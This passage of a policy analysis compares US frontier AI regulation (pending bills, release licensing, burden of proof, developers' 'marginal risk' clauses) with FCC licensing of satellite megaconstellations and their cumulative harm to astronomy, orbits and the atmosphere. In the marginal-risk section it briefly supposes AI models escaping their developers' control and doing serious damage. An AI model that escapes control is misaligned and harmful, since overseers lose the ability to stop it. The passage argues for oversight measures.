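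These laws differ a good deal, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks. Outsiders can then see what a company has promised, and courts and regulators can hold the company to it. The company still makes the first decision on whether to release a model everywhere except China.

### The proposals in Congress

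Congress has considered stronger rules but has not passed any. As of September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By early December, three serious frontier AI bills were under consideration. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

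Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. As introduced, it would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment (Policy Gradients, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). It defined a catastrophic risk much as California does, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage (US House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill was narrower than the draft it grew out of, the nearly 300-page Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because it would have overridden many state AI laws. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The revised bill sets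 no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act relies on independent organisations to test models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

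Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, a provision Anthropic said it would rewrite.

| Proposal | Approval needed before release? | Who has to make the case? | Can the regulator act alone? |
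|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No | The government, to block a model | Yes, in the July version |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | The developer, to get approval | Yes, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | No separate licence, but models must meet government standards | The developer on the standards, the government for an emergency halt | Yes |
| Anthropic's bill (leaked draft) | No | The government | No, it needs a court |

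The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they often are for a new model. Suppose evaluators can't tell whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to resolve that doubt before release. Under Anthropic's bill, the developer could release the model because the government couldn't show that a catastrophe was imminent.

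Requiring a regulator to go through a court protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it takes time. A week's delay allows a week of possible misuse of a hosted model, and a ruling even one day after an open-weight model is published comes too late. If the regulator can act alone, American companies can usually still challenge its decision in court, but the model stays off the market in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order.

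Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a narrower rule that would require developers to be able to shut their models down. Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to stop Anthropic's models. The requirement would help only with hosted models.

### Whether a release should need a licence

A satellite operator must persuade the FCC to grant a license before it can launch. An AI developer needs no such approval to sell a frontier model in the United States, so anyone worried about a model has to persuade the government to act before its release.

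A licence would make the most difference where a release can't be reversed. Fines and lawsuits may deter a company from publishing dangerous weights, but they can't retrieve weights once they are published. A licence would also make the developer produce the evidence, since it knows far more about its model than anyone else. And it would set the same minimum for every company, so a careful developer would not lose customers to a careless one. OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS.

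The government's conduct in 2026 is another reason. If it is going to hold up releases anyway, it would do better to use published standards and give reasons that a court can review. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It doesn't ask for a licence for every release.

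The main political objection is that a president could abuse the power. The Cato Institute warns that the risk of retaliation is especially high for AI because people use it to produce speech. The James Madison Institute argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and cites China as a warning. The Center for American Progress also worries that, under secret rules, an administration could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other. Public criteria and judicial review would reduce this danger, but a company that needs approval several times a year would still hesitate to sue the agency that grants it.

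Slow review is also a serious problem. The FCC took ten months over Starmind, and a frontier model might no longer be at the frontier after that long. OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone. According to an Institute for Progress estimate cited by Axios, CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out the administration's AI plan but had an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues more generally that a requirement for testing before release is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to test. It adds that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The problem therefore looks solvable with more money and staff, at least while so few companies are at the frontier.

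A licence also does little good if the regulator grants it almost automatically. The FCC's rules favour approval, and its licence for a million satellites did not settle the environmental objections. An AI licence that covered only cybersecurity, for example, could give a company official approval for a model whose other dangers nobody had examined. An American licence also would not bind a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights abroad.

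On balance, the case for requiring a licence is good for frontier open-weight releases, which are irreversible and few enough to review, and weaker for hosted models. Mandatory testing and a power to suspend a hosted model within hours would provide much of the same protection with less delay. Internal use would need its own rule, such as the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment, because a release licence would not cover models a company never releases.

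## Harm that accumulates across separately approved systems

A regulator can examine every satellite system carefully and still allow serious harm, because some harm depends on the total number of satellites. Suppose astronomy can tolerate 100,000 satellites, and ten companies each apply to fly 10,000. Each system would use a tenth of the limit, so the regulator approves all ten. An eleventh company then applies to fly another 10,000. Judged alone, its system is as harmless as the first, so the regulator approves it too. The total is now 110,000, which is over the limit, and the same reasoning will allow a twelfth system.

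The mismatch is larger for collisions. Any satellite can hit any other, so the number of possible collisions grows roughly with the square of the number of satellites. Suppose one system, alone in its band of altitudes and with no satellites maneuvering, would have one dangerously close approach a day. Ten such systems in the same band would have about 100 a day, and eleven would have about 121. The eleventh company could truthfully report one close approach a day among its own satellites, although its system would add about 21 to the total.

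Byers and Boley argued in 2023 that regulators should evaluate all the large systems together, whichever state or company launches them. DarkSky, which campaigns against light pollution, complains that the FCC's planned automated process would still assess each application in isolation.

### Trails, glare and radio noise

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. A lower number means a brighter object, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) recommends that satellites at altitudes up to 550 km be fainter than magnitude 7. Higher satellites cross a telescope's view more slowly, so they should be fainter still. *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) gives the limit above 550 km as 7 + 2.5 log₁₀(altitude/550), with altitude in km, which is about 7.65 at 1,000 km.

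A satellite becomes too faint to see with the naked eye under a perfectly dark sky at roughly magnitude 7. By coincidence, that is also roughly the brightness at which it stops saturating the camera of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which repeatedly photographs the whole southern sky. *Large or bright satellite constellations* (Hainaut, 2026) explains that a brighter satellite leaves a broad trail and a series of parallel "ghost" trails across neighbouring detectors.

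No Starlink design has met the limit on average. Anthony Mallama's *The Brightness of VisorSat-Design Starlink Satellites* (2021) reports an average magnitude of 5.92 for satellites with sunshades, 1.29 magnitudes fainter than the original design. In 2023 he and colleagues measured the larger V2 Mini at magnitude 7.87 from a standard distance of 1,000 km, which is about 6.6 from 550 km. AST SpaceMobile's BlueBird satellites, which connect directly to phones, are much brighter. Hainaut cites measurements of about magnitude 3.1.

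| Satellite | Average magnitude from 550 km | Brightness compared with the IAU limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original Starlink | 4.6 | 9 times |
| Starlink with visor | 5.9 | 2.7 times |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 6.6 | 1.5 times |
| AST SpaceMobile BlueBird | 3.1 | 36 times |

Satellite trails have so far done only modest damage to most images. *Crowded Orbits, Fading Skies* (Sathiaseelan, 2026), a policy brief from Cambridge Judge Business School, compiles the measurements. At the Xinglong Observatory in China, trails crossed 0.34% of one telescope's images in 2019 and 0.7% in 2023. For a second instrument there with a wider view, the share reached 19% at summer twilight. The Rubin Observatory has an even wider view, and its own assessments suggest that about 42,000 satellites would put a trail in up to 30% of its images.

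An image with a trail can still be partly usable, so Hainaut calculated how much of each image the trails would spoil. He compared the result with existing losses at the Very Large Telescope in Chile, which loses about 3% of its data to equipment failure and 10% to bad weather. About 64,500 satellites at magnitude 7 would spoil well under 1% of the telescope's data. A million would spoil 6–15% early in the night, and up to 28% in the worst part of the sky.

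Image loss for Rubin's camera depends far more on how bright the satellites are. Hainaut found that with a million satellites at magnitude 7, the camera would lose about 1% of an image taken straight overhead. At the brighter magnitude 6, it would lose 39% of that image, and all of an image taken low in the sky towards the Sun.

*The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin* (Jangid, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed simulation of a million satellites. It adds 998,240 satellites, based on SpaceX's application and each with large solar panels and radiators, to a year of Rubin's planned observations. On some nights more than 80% of the telescope's pointings contained a sunlit satellite, and the average over the year was about 20%. Most of the damage came near twilight, when the ground is dark but the satellites are still in sunlight. A typical twilight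 pointing had about 100 streaks, and twilight images lost an average of 5–10% of their pixels. Astronomers need those hours to look for near-Earth asteroids.

Jangid and colleagues put all their satellites between 686 and 1,002 km, in the four bands that SpaceX can't use until it files a final debris plan. Their figures therefore describe a complete Starmind, not its first years. But the first 100,000 satellites would do far more than a tenth of the damage. When the team modeled a tenth of the satellites, the average loss at twilight fell only to about 2.3%, because a single bright streak can ruin most of an image.

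Estimates of how much satellites would brighten the whole sky are much less certain. Hainaut found that a million satellites at magnitude 7 would add at most about 1.5% to the natural background. Jangid and colleagues found an increase of more than 1,000% near twilight. They assumed much brighter satellites and looked at an earlier hour, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap. DarkSky gives "up to 300%" for a million satellites, which matches what Hainaut found for 50,000 of Reflect Orbital's mirrors, not for data centres.

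The data-centre satellites could also be visible to the naked eye. If they reached magnitude 5, close to 2,000 of them would be visible an hour after sunset, according to Hainaut, compared with a few thousand stars. Boley and colleagues expect the satellites to form rings that sweep across the sky twice a day. They assumed that each satellite has an area of 800 square metres, but note that SpaceX has since told the FCC that it might use 1,500.

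Satellites can also leave trails in images from space telescopes, because many of these telescopes orbit below them. *Satellite megaconstellations will threaten space-based astronomy* (Borlaff, Marcum and Howell, 2025) simulated images from four space telescopes with about 560,000 satellites in orbit. Trails crossed 39.6% of the Hubble Space Telescope's images and about 96% of those from three newer telescopes with wider views. An earlier search of two decades of Hubble's archive found trails in 2.7% of exposures. Sathiaseelan gives the number of satellites in the simulation as 56,000, which seems to be a mistake and makes the simulated result look much closer than it is.

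Satellites also interfere with radio astronomy because their electronics give off faint radio noise at frequencies the operator never meant to use. Using the LOFAR radio telescope in the Netherlands, Bassa and colleagues (2024) found that this noise was up to 32 times as strong from second-generation Starlinks as from the first generation. At the Australian site of the Square Kilometre Array, a Curtin University team searched 76 million images and detected 1,806 different Starlinks, which affected up to 30% of the images in some of the data. A licence assigns the frequencies an operator may transmit on, so it does little to limit unintended noise.

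### Near misses and dead satellites

Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 manoeuvres to avoid collisions in a year, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026). The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* put the count a year earlier at 145,000 in six months. These counts show how much work avoidance takes, but few of the manoeuvres prevented an actual crash. SpaceX moves a satellite when it estimates a collision risk of about 3 in 10 million, while many operators wait until the risk is 1 in 10,000.

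In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) proposed the "CRASH Clock", the expected time until a possible collision between tracked objects in low Earth orbit if no satellite could manoeuvre. They treat the objects like molecules in a gas. In a band of volume *V*, the rate of encounters between satellites is ½*n*²*AvV*, where *n* is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, *A* is the target area and *v* is their typical relative speed. For the crowded band around 550 km alone, they get one possible collision about every 11 days. Doubling the density would cut the wait to less than three days.

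The CRASH Clock is an estimate of how long it would take for a possible collision to occur in low Earth orbit if every operator lost control of its satellites. It fell from 164 days at the start of 2018 to 3.0 days on 20 March 2026, according to the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page. The latest value, for 4 May 2026, is 2.5 days, according to FOD News' *New Peer-Reviewed Study Puts CRASH Clock LEO Collision Risk at 2.5 Days*. At that value, a 24-hour loss of control would carry a 33% chance of at least one possible collision, up from 0.6% in 2018. About a third more satellites, with the same distribution of altitudes, would raise that chance above 50%.

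Thiele and colleagues count two satellites passing within 10 metres as a possible collision, though many such passes would not end in one. A stricter definition gives a longer time but the same steep fall. The researchers wrote in Stuff (2026) that the clock is "not a countdown to the Kessler Syndrome", the chain reaction in which debris from one collision causes others. That chain reaction would take decades or centuries to develop. A total loss of control is unlikely, although a solar storm could cause a partial one. In May 2024 a storm made the upper atmosphere swell, and thousands of satellites manoeuvred at about the same time, which made satellite positions harder to predict.

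Mistakes in orbit last longer at higher altitudes. In low orbit, traces of air slow a satellite, so it sinks into thicker air and burns up. The air thins quickly with height, so a dead satellite usually falls from 550 km within about five years, but can take decades from 750 km and centuries from 1,000 km. It falls faster when the Sun is active, because the atmosphere expands.

To make Starlink safer, SpaceX announced plans to lower about 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 km, which would cut the time a dead one stays up by roughly 80%, according to Live in the Future. Starmind would instead use higher orbits, where dead satellites stay up longer. If SpaceX put a million satellites in the upper bands and 1% failed, 10,000 dead satellites would be left there, almost as many as all the Starlinks working today.

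### Metals and soot

Bringing satellites down quickly protects the orbits but pollutes the air. A satellite is largely aluminium, which turns into fine aluminium oxide particles when the satellite burns up, and these can help chlorine destroy ozone. Ferreira and colleagues (2024) estimated that a 250 kg satellite leaves about 30 kg of these particles, and that planned constellations could release more than 360 tonnes a year. Researchers flying through the stratosphere in 2023 found metals from spacecraft in about 10% of the larger sulphuric acid particles there.

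As it climbs, a Falcon 9 rocket burns kerosene and releases soot directly into the upper atmosphere, where no rain washes it out, so the soot warms the air far more than the same amount released near the ground. SpaceX's Starship burns methane, which should make less soot per tonne of fuel, but it uses far more fuel per launch.

The effect is still small. A 2026 study by Barker and colleagues, cited by Sathiaseelan, found that megaconstellations cause about a tenth of the ozone loss from all launches and re-entries, and that this total is small compared with the loss from sources on the ground. A 2025 paper described in Inside Climate News' *A Commercial Space Race Prompts a Thorny Question* found that a build-up of metal particles could change temperatures and winds in the upper atmosphere.

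If a million satellites each lasted five years, 200,000 would burn up every year. Even at one tonne each, which is probably low for a satellite 70 metres across, they would total 200,000 tonnes a year, compared with about 12,000 tonnes from meteoroids by a 2021 estimate. No one has tested the effect of burning up that much metal in the atmosphere.

### What operators did voluntarily

SpaceX took the astronomers' complaints seriously early on. In January 2020 it launched DarkSat, a Starlink satellite with a black coating that made it about half as bright as the others. But the coating absorbed sunlight and overheated the satellite, so SpaceX switched to visors that shaded the antennas and cut brightness by about 70%. It dropped the visors in 2021 because they blocked the lasers that link the satellites. SpaceX now uses a mirror-like film that reflects sunlight away from the Earth, and has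 offered the film to other operators.

In December 2022 the FCC made coordination with the US National Science Foundation (NSF) a condition of the second-generation Starlink licence. SpaceX and the NSF announced an agreement the next month. SpaceX said it would keep working towards dimming its satellites to magnitude 7 and would share their positions with astronomers. It has also worked with American radio observatories to turn Starlink's beams away from a telescope as a satellite passes over. This works well for intended signals but doesn't reduce the satellites' unintended radio emissions.

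These measures made each Starlink satellite about six times fainter, even as the satellites got larger, and no law required most of that reduction. But if an operator then flies six times as many satellites, the total light is the same as before.

Other operators didn't have to follow either. According to Boley and colleagues, AST SpaceMobile doesn't intend to meet the IAU limit for some of its satellites, and China's Guowang and Qianfan have not announced any efforts to dim theirs. SpaceX said in 2020 that it would aim for magnitude 7 but now regards that target as unrealistic. Voluntary dimming worked while it was cheap and the satellites were small. Larger satellites earn more, and an orbital data centre needs big panels and radiators that are hard to dim.

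Astronomers can also adapt by scheduling observations around the satellites. With about 40,000 satellites, Rubin could halve the number of images with streaks this way but would lose about 10% of its observing time, according to a study Sathiaseelan cites. Jangid and colleagues did not consider this approach for a million satellites because it works for a few thousand bright ones at most.

Operators have two good replies, the first of which is that people want the service. Starlink has more than 10 million customers, many of them in places where no company will lay a cable, and it keeps ships, aircraft and disaster zones connected. Byers and Boley question how many poor people can afford it, but a village clinic with its first reliable connection gains a great deal. Astronomers would have to show that a clear sky is worth more than that, and for the first few thousand satellites they probably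 can't. The operators' argument is much weaker for the last few hundred thousand satellites, and data centres can also be built on the ground instead of in orbit.

The other reply is that avoidance works. After hundreds of thousands of close approaches, the expert Pultarova quoted in July 2026 still spoke of a collision with a working Starlink as a future event. SpaceX's automated system reacts faster than human controllers could, and a single operator can coordinate its own satellites very well. Coordination is harder when the other satellite belongs to someone who doesn't share plans or answer messages. In 2019 the European Space Agency had to move a satellite out of a Starlink's way after failing to reach SpaceX by email, and China later complained to the United Nations about two near misses.

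### A limit on the total

Hainaut proposes keeping the number of satellites in orbit below about 100,000, provided they are all fainter than magnitude 7. With that many, an ordinary camera on a large telescope would lose about 3% of its data, the same share it loses to equipment failure. The brightness condition matters because Rubin's camera could tolerate more than 100,000 satellites at magnitude 7, but far fewer if they were even slightly brighter.

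| Magnitude from 550 km | Satellites that would cost Rubin's camera about 3% of its data |
|---|---|
| 7 | A million or more |
| 6 | About 2,000 |
| 5 | A few hundred |

The 100,000 figure is a judgement about acceptable loss, and Hainaut told Jain, writing for Live Science, that it is "not a hard number". HotHardware's *SpaceX's Million Satellite Plan Could Wreck Ground-Based Astronomy, ESO Study Warns* reports that he would prefer 50,000. His employer, the European Southern Observatory, argued for a cap in submissions to the FCC, as did the IAU and Britain's Royal Astronomical Society.

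Sathiaseelan wants the FCC to set a single limit on the total number of satellites across all operators, and to lower that limit as the satellites get brighter. An operator could then fly more satellites by making them fainter, so it would have a reason to keep dimming them. At present, it gains nothing from dimming them more than it has promised.

Existing plans would already take up most of such a limit. The six communications systems in the table of operators above would total about 75,000 satellites, leaving room for 25,000 more. Starmind alone would need forty times that room. It resembles the eleventh company's application, except that it is ten times the whole limit.

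Thiele and colleagues, who worry about crowded orbits, argue that orbital "carrying capacity" is not well defined because it depends on how much damage people will tolerate, what kinds of objects are in orbit and how well operators maintain them. They prefer to publish indicators like the CRASH Clock and track them over time. This avoids false precision, but a regulator still has to approve or reject each application, and the indicators don't set a level at which it should stop approving them.

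The FCC would also have to decide how to divide a cap. If it counted satellites already approved against the total, SpaceX would keep most of the room, and none would be left by the time countries without a space industry were ready to launch. The Space Review makes that complaint about the present system, and a badly designed cap would make the problem permanent. The FCC could instead reserve part of the total for latecomers or auction permits that expire.

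Economists tend to prefer charging operators a fee to capping the number of satellites. Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020) calculated that an annual fee on each satellite, rising to about $235,000 by 2040, would make operators account for the collision risk they impose on others. The fee would more than quadruple the industry's long-run value, because fewer satellites would be lost. A fee is easier to adjust than a cap and doesn't protect incumbents. However, their fee covers only collisions, and a rich enough company could pay it and still crowd the sky with satellites.

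The strongest objection to an American limit is that it binds only American licensees and foreign operators that want American customers. Sathiaseelan concedes this and wants a parallel standard through the UN's space committee, which works by consensus and is slow. If the United States stopped at its share and China did not, SpaceX would lose a lot while astronomers gained little. Still, the United States licenses almost two thirds of working satellites and most of the planned data centres, so a limit there would do more than one anywhere else. Bond University's *A new night sky* describes a more modest proposal by the space lawyers Gregory Radisic and Natalie Gillespie, a "Dark Skies Impact Assessment" that would model cumulative effects before a system goes ahead. It would at least show the regulator the total effect, without requiring agreement on a numerical limit.

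### AI models and "marginal risk"

Developers also assess frontier models one at a time. They ask whether a particular model, with its safeguards, could cause severe harm, but they don't have to add its risk to the risk from everyone else's models. The laws in California and New York don't make up for this, since they define a risk as catastrophic only if the harm comes from a "single incident", which would exclude ten thousand separate frauds, however many models contributed.

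Some frameworks go further and let a developer relax its requirements because others have already done harm. They rely on "marginal risk", the risk a release adds to what people can already do without it. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company relax its requirements after a rival's unsafe release only if it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The company must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

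Anthropic's policy of May 2025 included a similar clause. If a rival passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. When Anthropic dropped its training pledge in February 2026, it again cited competitors who would not stop.

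Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser, stating that Google's adoption of the safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta's framework from the same month included in its definition of danger whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A Meta model would not meet that test if another company's model already enabled the attack.

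These clauses have a serious defence. If anyone can already download a model that gives good instructions for a cyberattack, a second company protects nobody by refusing to answer the same questions. It only inconveniences honest users, such as people trying to fix security flaws, and sends them to the less careful company. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that critics of open models often skipped this comparison and blamed models for providing information that people could find with a search engine. OpenAI's conditions also stop it from becoming less careful than the least careful company, and the duty to announce a change gives outsiders a chance to object.

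The defence that a new AI model adds little risk works when an existing model can substitute for it, because an attacker who needs only one capable model gains little from a second. A second satellite constellation leaves its own trails in astronomical images regardless of the first, so the satellite comparison is unfair to AI developers in this respect.

But other AI risks do add up. Suppose each of five developers has a model with a 2% chance of escaping its control and doing serious damage. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one model does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. One developer's unsafe model doesn't make another's any safer, so each adds to the total risk. The risk from large-scale fraud and spam grows too, because more models mean more capacity. Marginal-risk clauses make sense for a recipe that is already public, but very little sense for a model that might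 act on its own. OpenAI's clause covers both, because it applies to every category the company tracks, including AI that improves itself.

The baseline for judging each release can also drift. Suppose a first release raises the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack from 1% to 2%, and ten later releases each add 0.1 percentage points. Each of the ten later developers can say it barely raised the existing risk, yet together they added as much as the first. Thiele and colleagues describe the same problem in orbit as "shifting baseline syndrome", in which people who grow up with littered orbits come to accept them as normal. They recommend comparing today's orbits with those at the start of the space age rather than with last year's.

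Regulators could ask AI developers to do something similar. A developer that wants to relax a safeguard would report the added risk twice, once relative to the models now on the market and once relative to those available on a fixed earlier date. It should also have to restore the safeguard if the rival model it used to justify the change is withdrawn, which is possible with a hosted model but not with published weights. Regulators can count satellites and astronomers can measure their brightness in magnitudes, but AI risk has no agreed unit. A government testing institute could start with a narrow measure, such as how far amateurs get with a fixed set of harmful tasks when they may use any model on the market, and publish the result each year.

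## What a licensing authority is allowed to consider

A regulator's mandate is the set of purposes for which the law lets it act. The regulator can't refuse a licence over a harm outside its mandate, however serious. If the harm is outside every agency's mandate, nobody in government has to weigh it before the activity begins.

American satellite licensing leaves several harms that no licensing agency considers. The FCC set aside the environmental and astronomical objections to Starmind, and the American Astronomical Society was right that no other licensing agency could consider the astronomers' objections. The National Science Foundation pays for telescopes but doesn't license satellites. The FAA studies the environmental effects of launches, but not the brightness of satellites in orbit.

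| Effect of a satellite system | US agency that considers it before approval |
|---|---|
| Radio interference | FCC |
| Debris and collisions | FCC, mostly one satellite at a time |
| Noise and pollution from launches | FAA |
| Trails in telescope images | None |
| Metals from satellites that burn up | None |

Congress could give an agency this job but hasn't. Mondaq, a legal news site, describes nearly a decade of attempts to pass a comprehensive commercial space law. It also mentions an executive order directing the Commerce Department to consider ways to regulate new kinds of space activity.

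### Why the FCC considers debris but not starlight

The FCC explained its view of its powers at length in July 2026, when it licensed Reflect Orbital's single test satellite, a steerable mirror called Earendil-1. The Communications Act lets the agency grant a radio licence only if doing so serves the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". The FCC cited court decisions holding that this broad phrase gives it no powers Congress withheld. In 2005, for example, an appeals court struck down an FCC rule that would have required television manufacturers to build in copy protection, because the agency's power over signals didn't extend to what a device does after receiving them. The FCC concluded that it licenses a satellite's radio equipment, which doesn't include a mirror.

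Debris isn't radio equipment either, but the FCC brought it within its mandate in 2004 by arguing that collisions make satellites costlier and less reliable, and that Congress had told it to encourage "the larger and more effective use of radio". Astronomers can't easily make the same argument, since a bright satellite doesn't stop anyone from using a radio. The FCC still included astronomy in its 2022 conditions for Starlink. Congress had not changed the relevant parts of the Communications Act by 2026, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright* to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. That made such a condition harder to defend if a company sued. The FCC cited the decision in the Reflect Orbital order.

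The FCC's legal argument is respectable, but the agency applied it unevenly. The benefits it counted for Earendil-1 included American leadership in space, innovation and economic growth, all of which depend on the mirror working, but it excluded the mirror when it considered harms. A regulator that counts the benefits of a whole project but only the harms from its radio will approve nearly everything. The FCC did add that, even if it had authority over the mirror, one satellite for two years would be unlikely to do much harm. That is reasonable for a single test satellite, but not for the tens of thousands Reflect Orbital hopes to fly, which the FCC refused to consider because the company hadn't yet applied for them.

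The FCC also defines some of the harms within its mandate very narrowly. Its debris rules let an applicant assume that a satellite has no risk of hitting a large object while it can manoeuvre. The rules don't cover the combined collision risk of a constellation. The agency asked for comments on this in 2020 and had adopted nothing by July 2026.

Under the rule on falling debris, each satellite must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone when it comes down. A million satellites that only just met this limit would cause about 100 casualties each time the operator replaced them all. Earendil-1's risk is much lower, at 1 in 119,400, but a million satellites with that risk would still cause about eight. SpaceX designs its Starlinks to burn up completely, so the real figure for its satellites may be far lower.

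### Environmental review before 2026

Astronomers had another way to get their objections considered. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" before taking them. The fullest study is an environmental impact statement. If the agency isn't sure that the effects will be significant, it can begin with a shorter environmental assessment. It can also exempt a whole category of its actions from both studies by finding that they normally have no significant effect, which is called a categorical exclusion. NEPA doesn't forbid harmful projects, so an agency that has properly studied the harm may still approve the project.

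In 1986 the FCC adopted a categorical exclusion that exempted almost everything it does from environmental assessment. An applicant had to prepare an assessment only in listed circumstances, such as building in a wilderness area, filling in a wetland, or putting high-intensity white lights on a tower in a residential neighbourhood. The FCC plainly wrote the list with towers in mind. Someone worried about a satellite had to petition the FCC and explain in detail why it might have a significant environmental effect. Pirate Wires noted shortly before the rules changed in 2026 that opponents could still petition and then sue.

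The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned the exclusion in November 2022. It found that the FCC had never documented why a 1986 exclusion should apply to large constellations. It recommended that the FCC examine whether licensing them normally has no significant effect, and review the exclusion regularly. The FCC agreed to do both.

Two lawsuits tested the FCC's approach in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which hears challenges to FCC licences. A federal court will consider a case only if the party bringing it has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the challenged decision causes and the court could remedy.

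In *Viasat v. FCC* (2022), Viasat argued that the FCC should have prepared an environmental assessment before letting SpaceX move 2,824 Starlink satellites to lower orbits. The court found the risk that a Starlink satellite would damage one of Viasat's too speculative to give Viasat standing. Viasat also stood to lose business to Starlink, but the National Environmental Policy Act exists to protect the environment, so a company can't use it to protect itself from competition. The court therefore never decided whether the FCC should have done the assessment.

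The satellite television company DISH joined the case with a complaint about radio interference, which the court did consider. DISH had studies suggesting that Starlink would exceed the power limits that protect its customers' reception. DISH lost because the FCC's rules let the agency rely on SpaceX's certification that Starlink would meet them, backed by a check at the ITU.

**International Dark-Sky Association v. FCC (2024).** The association, now called DarkSky International, challenged the licence for the first 7,500 second-generation Starlinks. It had standing because the satellites would spoil the night sky for members who observe or photograph it. The court rejected its environmental claim on the merits. Under the FCC's rules, the association had to show in detail that the licence might have a significant environmental effect, and the court accepted the agency's explanation of why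 the association had not done so. DISH again complained about the power limits and lost for much the same reason as before.

In both cases, the FCC had assumed that NEPA applied to satellites without deciding whether it did. In the Reflect Orbital order, the FCC cited both decisions to show that the D.C. Circuit had upheld this approach. Only the 2024 decision supports that, because in 2022 the court rejected the environmental claim without considering its merits. The astronomers lost in 2024 because they had not proved enough about 7,500 satellites, so someone with better evidence about a larger system might succeed.

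### The vote to exempt satellites

The FCC removed that possibility on 30 September 2026, eight weeks before it approved Starmind. It voted to exempt space activities from environmental review, according to *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (Jewett, 2026). The draft order published before the vote, *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (FCC, 2026), stated that launching, deploying and operating satellites are not "major Federal actions". If so, NEPA doesn't apply to them, however detailed a petition is. GAO had asked the FCC to find out whether large constellations have significant environmental effects, but under the new rule the agency doesn't need to know.

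TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, told the FCC that NEPA never applied in space. It pointed out that when Congress wants a law to apply there, it says so explicitly, as it did for patents on inventions used aboard American spacecraft. Congress also amended NEPA in 2023 to exclude actions whose effects are entirely outside the United States.

The word "entirely" is a problem for this argument because satellites also have effects on Earth. They burn up in the atmosphere and leave trails in images from telescopes in Arizona and Hawaii. The D.C. Circuit also rejected a similar argument in 1993, when it held that NEPA applied to the burning of waste at an American research station in Antarctica, because officials had made the decision in the United States and no other country had sovereignty over the site. The FCC likewise makes its licensing decisions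 in the United States, and no country has sovereignty over space. The FCC has a stronger argument under the Supreme Court's 2025 *Seven County* decision, which let an agency approve a railway in Utah without studying the oil drilling it would encourage. The FCC can argue that it similarly approves only the satellites' use of radio. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the railway company wouldn't drill the wells itself, while SpaceX builds and flies the satellites that the FCC authorises.

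The FCC's economic case was mostly about mobile phone networks rather than satellites. Its draft cited an industry study estimating that the old environmental and historic-preservation rules would cost mobile phone companies more than $2.2 billion over ten years. *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments* (Neenan, 2026) likewise describes a law that the agency had applied to towers and wireless equipment. These costs may justify lighter rules for phone masts, but the FCC had not been requiring environmental assessments for satellites, so lighter rules would save satellite operators little.

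The FCC also relied on evidence from towers to argue that its actions were harmless. It reported that only 51 of 6,452 applications to register antenna structures over six months had needed an assessment, and that no FCC action had ever required a full impact statement. Dinah Bear, a former general counsel of the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, warned that the broad exclusion "seriously risks the agency overlooking effects that it has not ever considered". The FCC answered that it had decades of experience, but none of it was with a million satellites, and the agency was unlikely to find significant effects where it hadn't required an assessment.

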